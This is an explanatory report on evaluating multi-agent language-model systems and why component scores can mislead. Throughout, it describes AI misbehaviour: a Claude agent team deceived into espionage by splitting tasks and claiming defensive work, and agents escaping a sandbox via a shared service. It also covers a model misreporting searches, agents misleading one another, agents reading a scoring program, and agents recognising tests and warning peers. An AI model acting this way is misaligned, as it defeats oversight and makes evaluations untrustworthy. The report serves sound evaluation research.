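Attackers deliberately set up a team of Claude agents for an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. They targeted about 30 companies and government agencies, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The attackers divided the campaign into tasks that looked harmless individually.

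Capability tests had predicted part of this. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company's evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. Anthropic had expected attackers to benefit, but how quickly they did so at scale stood out.

Refusal tests were less informative about a job divided this way. A system-level test that followed the whole job would probably have exposed the weakness, as Hagag and colleagues' experiments later did with other models. But the attackers also told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. That deception can work on a single agent too, so the division of tasks was not the only reason the safeguards failed.

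### When every component check passes

Systems also fail without any misconduct. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, sorted 150 incidents from open-source projects and companies into 23 failure modes. In their main example, a retriever finds documents and a generator uses them to write answers. The system's quality was far below normal for 11 days while every component check passed.

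The measure of quality was the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*), the share of the system's results that are correct, with recall (*R*), the share of all correct results that the system finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

It fell from 0.82 to 0.59 after a rebuild of the search index changed the scaling of the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts. Scaling matters because many retrievers score a document by multiplying its numbers pairwise with the question's and adding up the products. Suppose that a question has the embedding (1, 0), a relevant document (0.9, 0.44) and an irrelevant one (0.5, 0.87). The relevant document scores 0.9 and the irrelevant one 0.5. If the irrelevant document's numbers triple, its score rises to 1.5 and it ranks first, although its content has not changed. In the real system, the generator received irrelevant documents and wrote confident,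 wrong answers.

The component checks measured speed and error rates, and they passed because both components were running. A test of the retriever alone, on questions with known relevant documents, would probably have caught the fault.

The case is therefore better evidence against poor component tests than against component testing in general. Three of Paul and Nandy's five failure categories (retrieval, generation and tool failures) are failures within components, and the other two are orchestration and integration failures. This does not support their conclusion that such systems fail at the boundaries between components and not within them.

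### What the MAST catalogue adds

MAST (Cemri et al., 2025) is a catalogue of multi-agent failures. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that it is based on 1,642 traces, or records of runs, from seven software frameworks. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes MAST's 14 failure modes, which fall into three categories. These descriptions suggest that tests of a single agent could reveal some of the failure modes.

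| MAST category | Examples | Could a test of one agent reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent departs from its task or role, or the system has no rule for stopping | Partly, if the agent has its real role and instructions |
| Inter-agent misalignment | A conversation restarts, or an agent ignores what another told it | Only if the test includes messages from other agents |
| Task verification | An agent checks a result wrongly or not at all | Often, if the test gives the agent faulty work to check |

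*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as concluding that better models alone would not remove all these failures. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Newer models merged shared code more successfully in Anthropic's game experiment, but on the sepsis task the most capable model had the largest gap between teams and single agents.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later and larger catalogue, sorts 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. A random sample of 50 failures contained every broad category and 81% of the detailed types, but finding 99% of the types took 2,000 failures. A small system-level test can therefore reveal the common ways a team fails, but will probably miss rare ones, such as an agent refusing to revise a wrong answer.

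The list of failure modes also depends on the architecture. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep private information. Three MAST modes, including loss of the conversation history, did not occur, but the study found other modes that are not in MAST.

If evaluators could predict a team's likely failures from its design, they would know what to test. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls such prediction feasible after matching three observed failures, one of them only loosely, to the MAST failure taxonomy. But classifying three failures afterwards is much easier than predicting the next one, and even classification is uncertain. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models judging the same failed run can disagree about the cause.

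### Why incident records cannot give a failure rate

Incident records alone can't show how often component tests give false reassurance, because they mainly cover systems that passed the tests and then failed. Evaluators also need to know how many systems passed and then worked.

| | System works | System fails |
|---|---|---|
| Component tests passed | Nobody writes a report | May appear in incident records |
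| Component tests failed | Company usually never launches it | Company usually never launches it |

Paul and Nandy's catalogue of 150 incidents can't be used to work out how often component tests give false reassurance, because that also depends on how many systems passed the tests and didn't fail. Suppose all 150 incidents had occurred in different systems that had passed good component tests. The tests would have given false reassurance half the time if 300 such systems were in use, but only 0.05% of the time if there were 300,000. The catalogue also can't be used to count false alarms, where a company abandons a system that would have worked.

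The recorded failures are not a representative sample either, because a failure is recorded only if someone notices it and is willing to disclose it. The retrieval fault went unnoticed for 11 days, and other silent faults may never be discovered. A spectacular failure can attract an investigation like METR's, which used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

Records of successful runs can change which behaviours look dangerous. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both successful and failed runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, needless repetition of steps was common in both groups, at 71% and 59%, so it is a poor predictor of failure. Incorrect verification is a useful warning sign because it occurred in 66% of failed runs but only 14% of successful ones.

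How strong a warning it is depends on how often the system fails overall. If 10% of runs fail, a run with incorrect verification has a 34% chance of being a failure:

0.10 × 0.66 / (0.10 × 0.66 + 0.90 × 0.14) ≈ 0.34.

If half of all runs fail, the chance is about 83%. A catalogue of failures alone provides neither the 14% nor the overall failure rate.

A single incident can refute a bound, such as a claim that agents in separate sandboxes will never communicate. To estimate how often forecasts fail, evaluators would have to record a forecast for every system before launch and then track all the systems, including those in which nothing goes wrong.

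## Which tests fall between one model and the whole system?

A company that distrusts solo scores can still make some decisions without running its complete system. Evaluators can pair a model with a scripted teammate, test two real agents together, or calculate a group's behaviour from measurements of one member. They can also plant errors and follow them through the system, or use contracts to restrict the agents so that certain outcomes become impossible. The table lists these methods roughly from the fewest resources required to the most, although contracts mainly require engineering work rather than test runs.

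| Method | What evaluators measure | What they infer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted teammate | One model's reaction to a planned problem | How it would behave in other teams | Teammates that adapt freely |
| Pair or small group | The results of the actual agents together | The results of a larger system that contains them | Other members and group size |
| Response function | One agent's choices in many social situations | How a group will develop | Influences missing from the measurement |
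| Fault injection | How far planted errors travel | Which connections need checks | Faults that nobody planted |
| Contracts | Whether each part keeps a promise when its inputs meet a condition | A limit on what the whole system does | Everything the promises don't cover |

### Scripted teammates

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* describes the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark of November 2026, which tests a model as a member of a team of two to five. One teammate follows a branching script, and any others are live language models. AI judges label each message from the tested model, for example as complying or objecting, and the label determines which fixed line the scripted teammate sends next. The script gives every tested model the same problem while still letting the teammate react to what the model does.

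The 240 tasks cover eight dimensions of teamwork, with 30 for each. The researchers took 94 of them from real records, such as accident reports and clinical cases, and adapted the rest from existing benchmarks. Each task has three versions. The model works alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, and finally in a team where the scripted teammate causes a problem. Only tasks that the model solves alone count towards its score, so that a lack of ability doesn't look like bad teamwork.

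In one task, the model places orders for a university, and a supplier announces that prices will rise by 9% on Monday. A colleague on leave has an order worth £18,640 planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra found the colleague's order and placed it early, while Claude Opus 5.5 protected only its own orders from the price rise. In a similar task about a list of operations, Opus noticed a problem on a colleague's list, while Astra never opened that list. Both models could do both tasks alone.

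Gemini 4 Argon scored highest of the 18 models, with 76.6 out of 100 at its default setting and 82.2 with more reasoning. Every model scored 20 to 47 points lower when the teammate caused a problem. The next table compares Gemini 4 Argon with Claude Fable 5.1. They are less than one point apart on an index of general capability but 11 points apart as teammates.

| Dimension | Problem in the test | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
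|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting unsafe pressure | A teammate pushes for a dangerous shortcut | 98 | 95 |
| Reporting misconduct | A teammate falsifies or hides a result | 100 | 100 |
| Sharing and seeking information | A teammate doesn't realise that it holds the decisive fact | 94 | 74 |
| Emotional intelligence | A teammate with a key fact gets upset and withdraws | 53 | 37 |
| Keeping the team on track | A senior teammate gets absorbed in a minor problem | 67 | 85 |
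| Handling conflict | A teammate insists on its own terms and threatens to leave | 30 | 9 |
| Taking initiative | Nobody is responsible for something the team needs | 73 | 54 |
| Taking over | A weaker model cheated earlier in the session | 98 | 70 |

Each dimension has at most 30 tasks, so some of these differences are uncertain. Fable's lead in keeping the team on track, for example, could be due to chance. The overall gap of 11 points is larger than the statistical uncertainty. The models were scored on different tasks, since Fable solved only 186 alone and Gemini 230, but this doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers estimated the missing results, no model moved by more than one place in the ranking.

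The researchers have shown that these scores are reliable, but not yet that they predict the results of real teams. Repeated runs gave almost the same scores (*r* ≥ 0.98), and the models ranked in much the same order on 80 held-out tasks as on the public ones. But the held-out tasks are of the same kind, so they don't provide an independent measure to check the scores against. Before anyone uses the scores to choose models for teams, the researchers want evidence that the scores predict a model's contribution elsewhere better than its general capability does. General capability accounts for 85% of the variance in the scores, so a company might choose nearly the same models without the benchmark.

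The choice of criterion could even reverse a result. In the conflict tasks, a model gets full marks for reaching the best joint deal, half marks for holding firm without reaching it, and none for giving in to the teammate's weaker offer. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reached the best deal in only 14% of tests. Deals made after giving in were worth 93% of the best possible total on average, compared with 90% for deals made after holding firm. About a quarter of the runs in which the model held firm ended without a deal. If a missing deal counts as zero, models with better conflict scores tended to earn less for their teams (*r* = −0.55). This part of the score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model if a company cares about the value of its deals.

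The score is also a poor forecast of a team's success rate, because it leaves out the tasks that the model can't do. How often a model takes the initiative depends on how much other work it has. In an earlier round of tests, three models took the initiative in 92% of runs on quiet workdays and 72% on busy ones.

At list prices, the tested model's usage cost between $1.80 and $662 for the whole benchmark, excluding the live teammates and judges. A subset of 40 tasks needs 17% of the runs and ranks the models almost the same way as the full benchmark, so a company could use it to decide which models to try in real teams.

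### Testing the agents that will work together

A scripted test can't show how a model will work with the specific agents it will join, so evaluators can run the planner with the executor, or the executor with the reviewer. With ten candidate models for each of three roles, there are 300 possible pairs. In practice, a company would test only the pairs that remain after the solo tests.

There are good reasons to test an agent with its exact partner. CooperBench and *The Collaboration Gap*, two studies cited in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, found that agents that do well alone can do worse together. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) lists research that links conformity in models with group size, task difficulty, the peers' identity, earlier agreement with those peers, and their confidence relative to the model's.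 Replacing one agent can change several of these factors at once.

The pair should also be tested with the communication channel it will use in deployment. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models tended to conform more when votes were public. A test with secret votes could therefore underestimate how much the agents will influence one another in a system with public votes.

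Multiplying the results of pair tests can give a wrong forecast for the whole team. Suppose the planner leaves out one of the employee's conditions in 10% of plans, and the executor books exactly what the plan says. A test of this pair finds that 10% of trips are wrong. Evaluators then test the executor with the reviewer, plant some booking mistakes, and find that the reviewer misses 10% of them. Multiplying the two rates gives a forecast that 1% of trips will go wrong. But the reviewer's rate applies only to bookings that differ from the plan. The reviewer compares bookings with the plan, so it approves every trip where the plan itself was wrong, and the true rate is 10%. Evaluators can correct the forecast by giving the reviewer bookings made from the real planner's plans, which means testing all three agents in sequence.

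### Calculating a group from one agent

Large groups are expensive to run, but evaluators can cheaply ask one agent what it would do in many different situations. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed an agent a list of its peers' choices between two meaningless letters and recorded which letter it chose. For nine of ten models, the probability of choosing the first letter approximately followed

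P(*m*) = ½ × (1 + tanh(β*m*)).

This formula comes from the later opinion experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, where *m* is the first option's lead and β is the pull of the majority. It omits their term *h* for an agent's own leaning, because the researchers regularly swapped the letters to cancel that leaning.

Suppose a travel company's agents have to agree on one of two equally good file formats. At first, 60% use format A, so *m* is 0.2. In each round, every agent sees the current shares and chooses again. The table shows the expected share of agents using format A for two models that differ only in β.

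| | β = 2 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| Round 1 | 69% | 58% |
| Round 2 | 82% | 56% |
| Round 3 | 93% | 55% |
| In the long run | 98% | 50% |

A single agent facing a 60% majority follows it 69% of the time with one model and 58% with the other. This modest difference determines whether the group agrees almost completely or stays divided. The boundary between these outcomes is at β = 1, where an agent responds to the majority just strongly enough to keep a small majority from shrinking.

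A group of *N* agents becomes unanimous quickly only if β exceeds roughly ½ ln *N*. With β = 2, the limit is about 55 agents, and a few dissenters usually remain in larger groups. In simulations with 50 agents, groups running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus became unanimous every time, while groups running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

For most models, β fell as the group grew, so evaluators need to measure it at the planned group size. The researchers estimated that the largest group able to reach unanimity in a reasonable time was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The method doesn't depend on these models, which are now old.

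De Marzo and colleagues (2026) also used the version with *h* to calculate how many manipulators it takes to change a group's opinion. They added agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them. On one question, 35 such agents changed the group's opinion, and the change lasted after they were removed. On another, even 225 had no lasting effect. Across models and questions, the calculated tipping points agreed well with the observed ones on average. Measurements of one agent can therefore help forecast whether an attack on a group will succeed.

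### Memory, networks and mixed groups

The agents in those experiments had no memory and saw everyone's opinion. Flint and colleagues included memory in their 2025 calculation for the word-choice game. Their equation tracks the share of agents in each memory state, using the measured probability that an agent in one state moves to another after meeting an agent in a given state. It explained why some large groups never settled on a single word. Like their simulations, this calculation is practical only when agents have few possible histories.

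Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied agents that see only the accounts they follow in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. In networks of 1,000 agents running on a small Mistral model, each agent decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of those accounts had shared it. If 2 of 10 accounts had shared the post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. If 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The fraction of accounts that had shared the post was the same in both cases, so a response function that uses only that fraction would be wrong for at least one of these agents.

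An agent decided again whenever another contact shared the post, which gave it several chances. If *f*(*m*, *k*) is now the probability that an agent with *k* contacts shares when *m* of them have shared, its probability of having shared by that point is

1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)).

For example, an agent that shares 10% of the time after one contact and 30% after two has a 37% chance of sharing by the second contact (1 − 0.9 × 0.7). Baumann and Starnini used such probabilities to predict how far posts would spread in the full simulations, usually with small errors. Averaging the responses over agents with different numbers of contacts changed their forecasts for networks with a few very well-connected agents by 17 to 38 percentage points on average.

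The setup partly guarantees the good result, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge, because the agents knew only the post and the two numbers that the researchers had measured. The measurements also took more than two million queries per post, because they asked the model 200 times for every combination of *m* and *k*, up to 155 contacts. Simulating the spread of one post once takes several thousand queries. For a well-connected network, measuring the response function therefore saves money only if evaluators want forecasts for many networks or starting conditions.

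Evaluators can instead fit the response function to a sample of group runs. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) did this with groups of 32 agents that discussed mathematics questions or political statements for eight rounds. Each agent had its own persona and both friendly and unfriendly contacts. The fitted formula predicted individual agents' later opinions from the initial opinions alone. Its accuracy was 61% to 77%, on a measure that gives equal weight to agents that change their minds and agents that don't. A baseline that assumes no agent ever changes its mind scored 53% to 65%.

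The formula was better at predicting how often each kind of group outcome would occur, such as convergence on one opinion or a change of majority. Its predicted frequencies were off by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. It could not reliably predict a single group's outcome, because groups with identical agents, contacts and questions often ended differently. Evaluators should therefore expect probabilities from such a forecast and compare them with the results of many runs.

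The formula was about as accurate as before for a mixed group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the file format example, a group with equal numbers of both kinds of agent would settle at about 85% for format A if each agent gives all its peers the same weight. If agents trust some models more than others, evaluators need a separate response for each combination.

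Other influences missing from the tests can also make the forecast wrong. If an orchestrator turns a worker into a reviewer halfway through a job, measurements of it as a worker may no longer apply. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models conform most on the tasks they find hardest, so a β measured on easy questions would be too low for difficult ones. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every model conformed to answers close to its own but hardly at all to distant ones, and ten peers often had no more influence than five. Some models also change their opinions according to different rules. Standard models of opinion change fitted most of the groups in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), but they fitted agents running on Mistral Large poorly.

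### Planting faults and following them

Engineers use fault injection to study failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. They deliberately cause the failures at chosen points and observe what happens next. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes this as a standard way to test dependable systems. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) lets evaluators delay a model's reply, make a tool time out or hold up a message between agents. It records the fault in the same log as the rest of the run.

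Evaluators can also plant false information. Singh and Pawar, in *The Hallucination Snowball*, put errors into the first stage of a pipeline whose later stages turned facts into calculations and then into prose. The probability that an error escaped detection was 24.6% at one handoff and 48.3% at the next, which suggests that errors become harder to catch as agents build on them. A fault can change a system's route too. In an example from Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), a team of agents analysing quarterly revenue misreads a table and gets absurd growth rates, but takes a different course instead of stopping.

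Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, provide a way to measure both effects. They compare two runs and rate the difference in each component's output. For a category, the difference is 0 or 1. For a text, it depends on how similar the meanings are. The sensitivity of a connection is the average of

change in the later output / change in the earlier output.

A sensitivity above 1 means the connection amplifies changes, and a sensitivity below 1 means it dampens them. If a change of 0.2 in the travel plan typically changes the bookings by 0.5, the first connection's sensitivity is 2.5. If that change in the bookings changes the reviewer's report by 0.1, the second connection's sensitivity is 0.2. Multiplying the two gives a sensitivity of 0.5 for the whole path.

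Nilayam and Nayak tested this on two companies' conversational systems and a public question-answering pipeline. In the first system, the product of the sensitivities along a path came within about 4% of the value they measured directly. But they took all the measurements from runs of the complete system, so the result doesn't show that isolated component tests would have predicted that value.

Average sensitivities can also hide abrupt changes. In the first system, the document search's sensitivity to changes in the component that rewrites the user's question averaged 1.13, but the median was only 0.65. Most changes shrank, while a few made the search return very different documents. In some runs, the planner's output then changed by only about 0.01 overall, but in a category that determined the system's next step.

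When Nilayam and Nayak swapped the rewriter's instructions, 37.5% of runs took a different path, compared with 12.9% of ordinary repeated runs of the same request. Part of the increase may be because they chose inputs close to a decision boundary for the swap. The question-answering pipeline had no branches, so its path never changed.

A company can use these measurements to decide where to add a check or which components to test again after an upgrade, but they don't show whether a change improves or worsens the result. A connection that dampens errors may also dampen improvements, so a better planner might have little effect on the final result. Nilayam and Nayak also advise measuring again after any large change to a model, its instructions or a search index.

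### Contracts between components

A contract states what a component guarantees if its inputs meet certain conditions. Computer scientists call the method of combining such contracts assume-guarantee reasoning. Let A be a condition on the employee's request, B a condition on the plan and C a condition on the bookings. Evaluators establish two contracts:

- Planner: if A, then B.
- Executor: if B, then C.

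So if A holds, C holds for the planner and executor together. Evaluators can check each contract separately. If the company replaces the planner, they only have to recheck the first contract, as long as B stays the same and covers everything the executor relies on.

The method also works for components that sometimes fail. Suppose the planner breaks its contract on 1% of requests, and on another 2% the plan meets B but the executor's bookings don't meet C. Then at most 3% of trips violate C, whether or not the failures are independent. This bound holds only if the 2% applies to the plans this planner actually writes.

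Evaluating two agents that message each other takes an extra step. If each agent's contract guarantees good behavior only as long as the other behaves well, both could misbehave at once without either breaking its contract. Evaluators have to show that both guarantees hold at the start, and that each agent will meet its guarantee in the next round if both have met theirs so far.

When agents write to each other in open-ended language, condition B is the main difficulty. A program can check that a plan contains a departure date, a return date and a price, but it can't reliably check that the plan includes everything the employee wanted. An AI checker can try, but it makes its own errors and may overlook the same things as the planner. A plan in the correct format can also contain a sentence that changes what the executor does, such as the statement of approval in Liu and colleagues' experiment.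 Tests can cover only a tiny part of what one agent might write to another.

Nilayam and Nayak propose statistical substitutes. Evaluators can check whether a component's test inputs resemble those it receives in use. They can also set a "drift budget", the largest upstream change that leaves the next component's output within its normal variation. These checks can reveal that an assumption has stopped holding, but they don't guarantee that it will hold for the next message.

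Contracts are much easier to guarantee when they concern what agents can do rather than what they write. If the payment tool rejects every payment above €500, no plan, however misleading, can make the executor exceed that amount in a single payment. The company can guarantee this limit without assuming anything about what the planner writes.

The limit still has to match the outcome the company cares about. An agent could split a €900 booking into two payments of €450, and ten agents could each spend €500. To control total spending, the company has to set the limit on the shared account. The tool must also keep a correct total when two agents pay at the same moment, and the agents must have no other way to pay. OpenAI's agents got around their sandbox through a service that many sandboxes shared, so evaluators should test such shared services as well as each agent's own permissions.

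## How far can a system-level test be trusted?

When limits and smaller tests aren't enough, a company can assemble all its agents in a sandbox, give them realistic tasks and count the failures. It then no longer has to infer the team's behaviour from that of its members. But the sandbox result is still a forecast of what will happen after launch, so evaluators should compare it with the later outcome, as they would a component score.

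OpenAI researchers have compared pre-release predictions with behaviour after release for single models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and again in real traffic after the new model's release. When a misbehaviour's real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

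The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real figure was 35.2. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate for GPT-5.4 than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, but a company doesn't know in advance which ones will change. A simulation of a team of agents is unlikely to be more accurate, since it also has to reproduce the exchanges between them.

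### More configurations than anyone can test

If a team has five roles and four candidate models for each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to assign the models. Four topologies and three versions of the instructions raise the number of configurations to 12,288, and testing each one 300 times would take about 3.7 million runs. Evaluators therefore test a few configurations and have to decide how far the results apply to the others.

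Hagag and colleagues showed that topology can change how often a team completes harmful tasks. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues report large effects from a smaller change in their position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (May 2026). They varied only the order in which four agents considered a loan application. The agents acted as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each one saw the application and all earlier opinions, and the last one made the decision. The 5,760 invented applications covered every combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes.

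| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 19.0 points |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 6.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 8.4 points |

The small model's approval rate varied by 59 points and the larger models' rates by about 21, which is still a lot for a lender. Bajaj and colleagues argue that larger models make such effects stronger, but here the effect was weaker in the larger models. Their better evidence for the claim is that agents running on large models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier error, while agents running on the small model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors.

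The paper has other weaknesses. Its main text gives narrower ranges than its detailed results. It also reports no repeated runs, but with 5,760 applications per order, chance should move an approval rate by only about 1 point, so it can't explain a 21-point range. The models are old, and the results for each order include the team's approval rate but not its accuracy.

A company that fixes the order of its agents can test that one order. The danger is greater if the order can change after launch, for example because an orchestrator decides which agent goes first. Five agents can act in 120 orders, but evaluators may be able to start with those likely to produce the most extreme results. The small model approved the fewest applicants when the risk manager or regulator came early, and the most when the consumer advocate or data scientist came first.

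Bajaj and colleagues also had the four agents decide separately and a judge combine their opinions. This removed the order effect, since no agent saw another's opinion. But the small model then approved 98.3% of applications, including about 95% of those with low credit scores. A test that checked only whether results were stable would have favoured a system that barely distinguished between applicants.

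### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose that a serious failure has probability *p* in each run. The chance that *n* independent runs all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound on *p*, evaluators look for the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, or 1% after 300 clean runs. A company that wants to promise no more than one failure in 10,000 trips needs about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the company needs about 47,000 runs to make the same promise.

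Agents that share an environment provide less evidence than the same number of independent agents. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, simulated an office in which personal agents divided work on behalf of their employees. Two of the employees privately refused to work with the same colleague, so their agents competed for the only task that avoided him. Across the seven open-weight models, there were 140 such agents but only 70 runs. Each agent's actions affected its rival, so Taraz and colleagues don't treat the agents as independent samples.

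If ten agents take part in each of 30 runs and none misbehaves, the safe method is to count runs. Dividing 3 by 30 gives a bound of 10% on the share of runs with any misbehaviour. Dividing 3 by 300 gives a bound of 1%, but this treats the agents as independent, and they tend to fail together if misbehaviour spreads within a run. Even separate runs may be connected, as when AISI's agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left. Between runs, evaluators have to reset everything the agents can change, including shared servers and accounts.

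### Identical runs, different scores

Measuring common failures also requires repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on 500 software repair tasks. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness, did not make the results repeatable. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time.

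Small differences early in a run can lead an agent to a different strategy. According to *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, scores vary most on complex tasks that span several applications, because runs can diverge at more points. Messages between agents add such points, so team results may vary even more.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) follows Bjarnason and colleagues' advice to use a power analysis, which calculates how many runs it takes to detect a difference of a given size. If a configuration's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, evaluators need about four complete runs of each configuration for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point improvement.

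### Does the sandbox resemble the deployment?

More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they can't correct for an unrealistic sandbox. Stopping a test early is a common shortcut, but it can underestimate cheating that spreads over time. On one problem in Vaid's networks without warnings from honest agents, the cheating rate after one round was only about a third of the rate three rounds later.

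Evaluators also often use language models in place of customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones, so evaluators can't correct the forecast by adding a constant.

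Checks on the simulator can miss serious faults too. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a deliberately biased simulator that gave one agent more favourable feedback. The bias changed the agents' scores and ranks, but three sets of checks failed to detect it.

Simulated customers can still be useful for choosing what to test on real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of a customer service agent at the bank Nubank. The scores correlated strongly, although four versions is a small sample. Nubank uses simulation to reject poor candidates and look for large improvements, then tests promising versions on customers. In a live test, one model chosen this way raised the share of cases resolved without human help by 8.8 percentage points. Reid and colleagues similarly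 recommend increasing exposure in stages and combining several kinds of evidence.

Even a realistic test can become outdated. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, partly because OpenAI updated the model's instructions and made other adjustments. A team can also encounter agents that were not in the test. All five agents in each of Taraz and colleagues' offices ran on the same model, but employees' personal agents could run on different models, and any of their developers could release an update the day after a test.

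### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

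*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a more varied set of transcripts. It measured recognition with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's models, the newest did best. The models were asked to make this judgement, so the results don't show whether they would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

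Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test in which models control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 39% when it did not. The other two open-weight models showed the same pattern. If suspecting a test made the models more cautious, the results understate the danger. But the most obviously dangerous tasks may make models both more suspicious and more cautious.

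Taraz and colleagues found no such pattern. About a quarter of their agents suspected a test, though the share ranged from 2% to 74% depending on the model. Among the agents competing for the task, 83% of those that suspected a test misled the others, compared with 74% of those that showed no sign of suspecting one. Most of this small difference arose because the models that were more often suspicious also misled more often, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect of suspicion itself.

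Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack with publicly available models. Some agents found the scoring program and concluded that they would score better if they asked other agents for help, which was the misbehaviour the researchers were counting. The researchers excluded runs in which agents had read the program.

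An agent that suspects it is being tested can make other agents suspicious too. GLM 5.3 occasionally left notes warning other agents that parts of the environment seemed simulated. If each of five agents independently has a 20% chance of becoming suspicious, about 67% of runs will contain at least one suspicious agent. Evaluators can look for such warnings, but finding none doesn't prove that no agent was suspicious. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of each of six models.

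*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes a model's suspicion of being tested that is caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. Evaluators can make the environment more realistic, but a task may still look like a test because nobody yet gives models such high-stakes work.

Evaluators can improve the test environment by replaying records of real use. But a new agent may take actions that aren't in the record, and evaluators can't safely run it on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' replies. When a judge compared these simulated runs with real ones, it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original record, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only versions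 of network services.

### Building a test and changing it

Evaluators used to build a new environment for almost every multi-agent experiment, which made the results hard to compare. Orbit, a software framework from July 2026, offers a common set of parts for building these environments. It extends Inspect, a framework for AI evaluations, to long runs with many independent agents.

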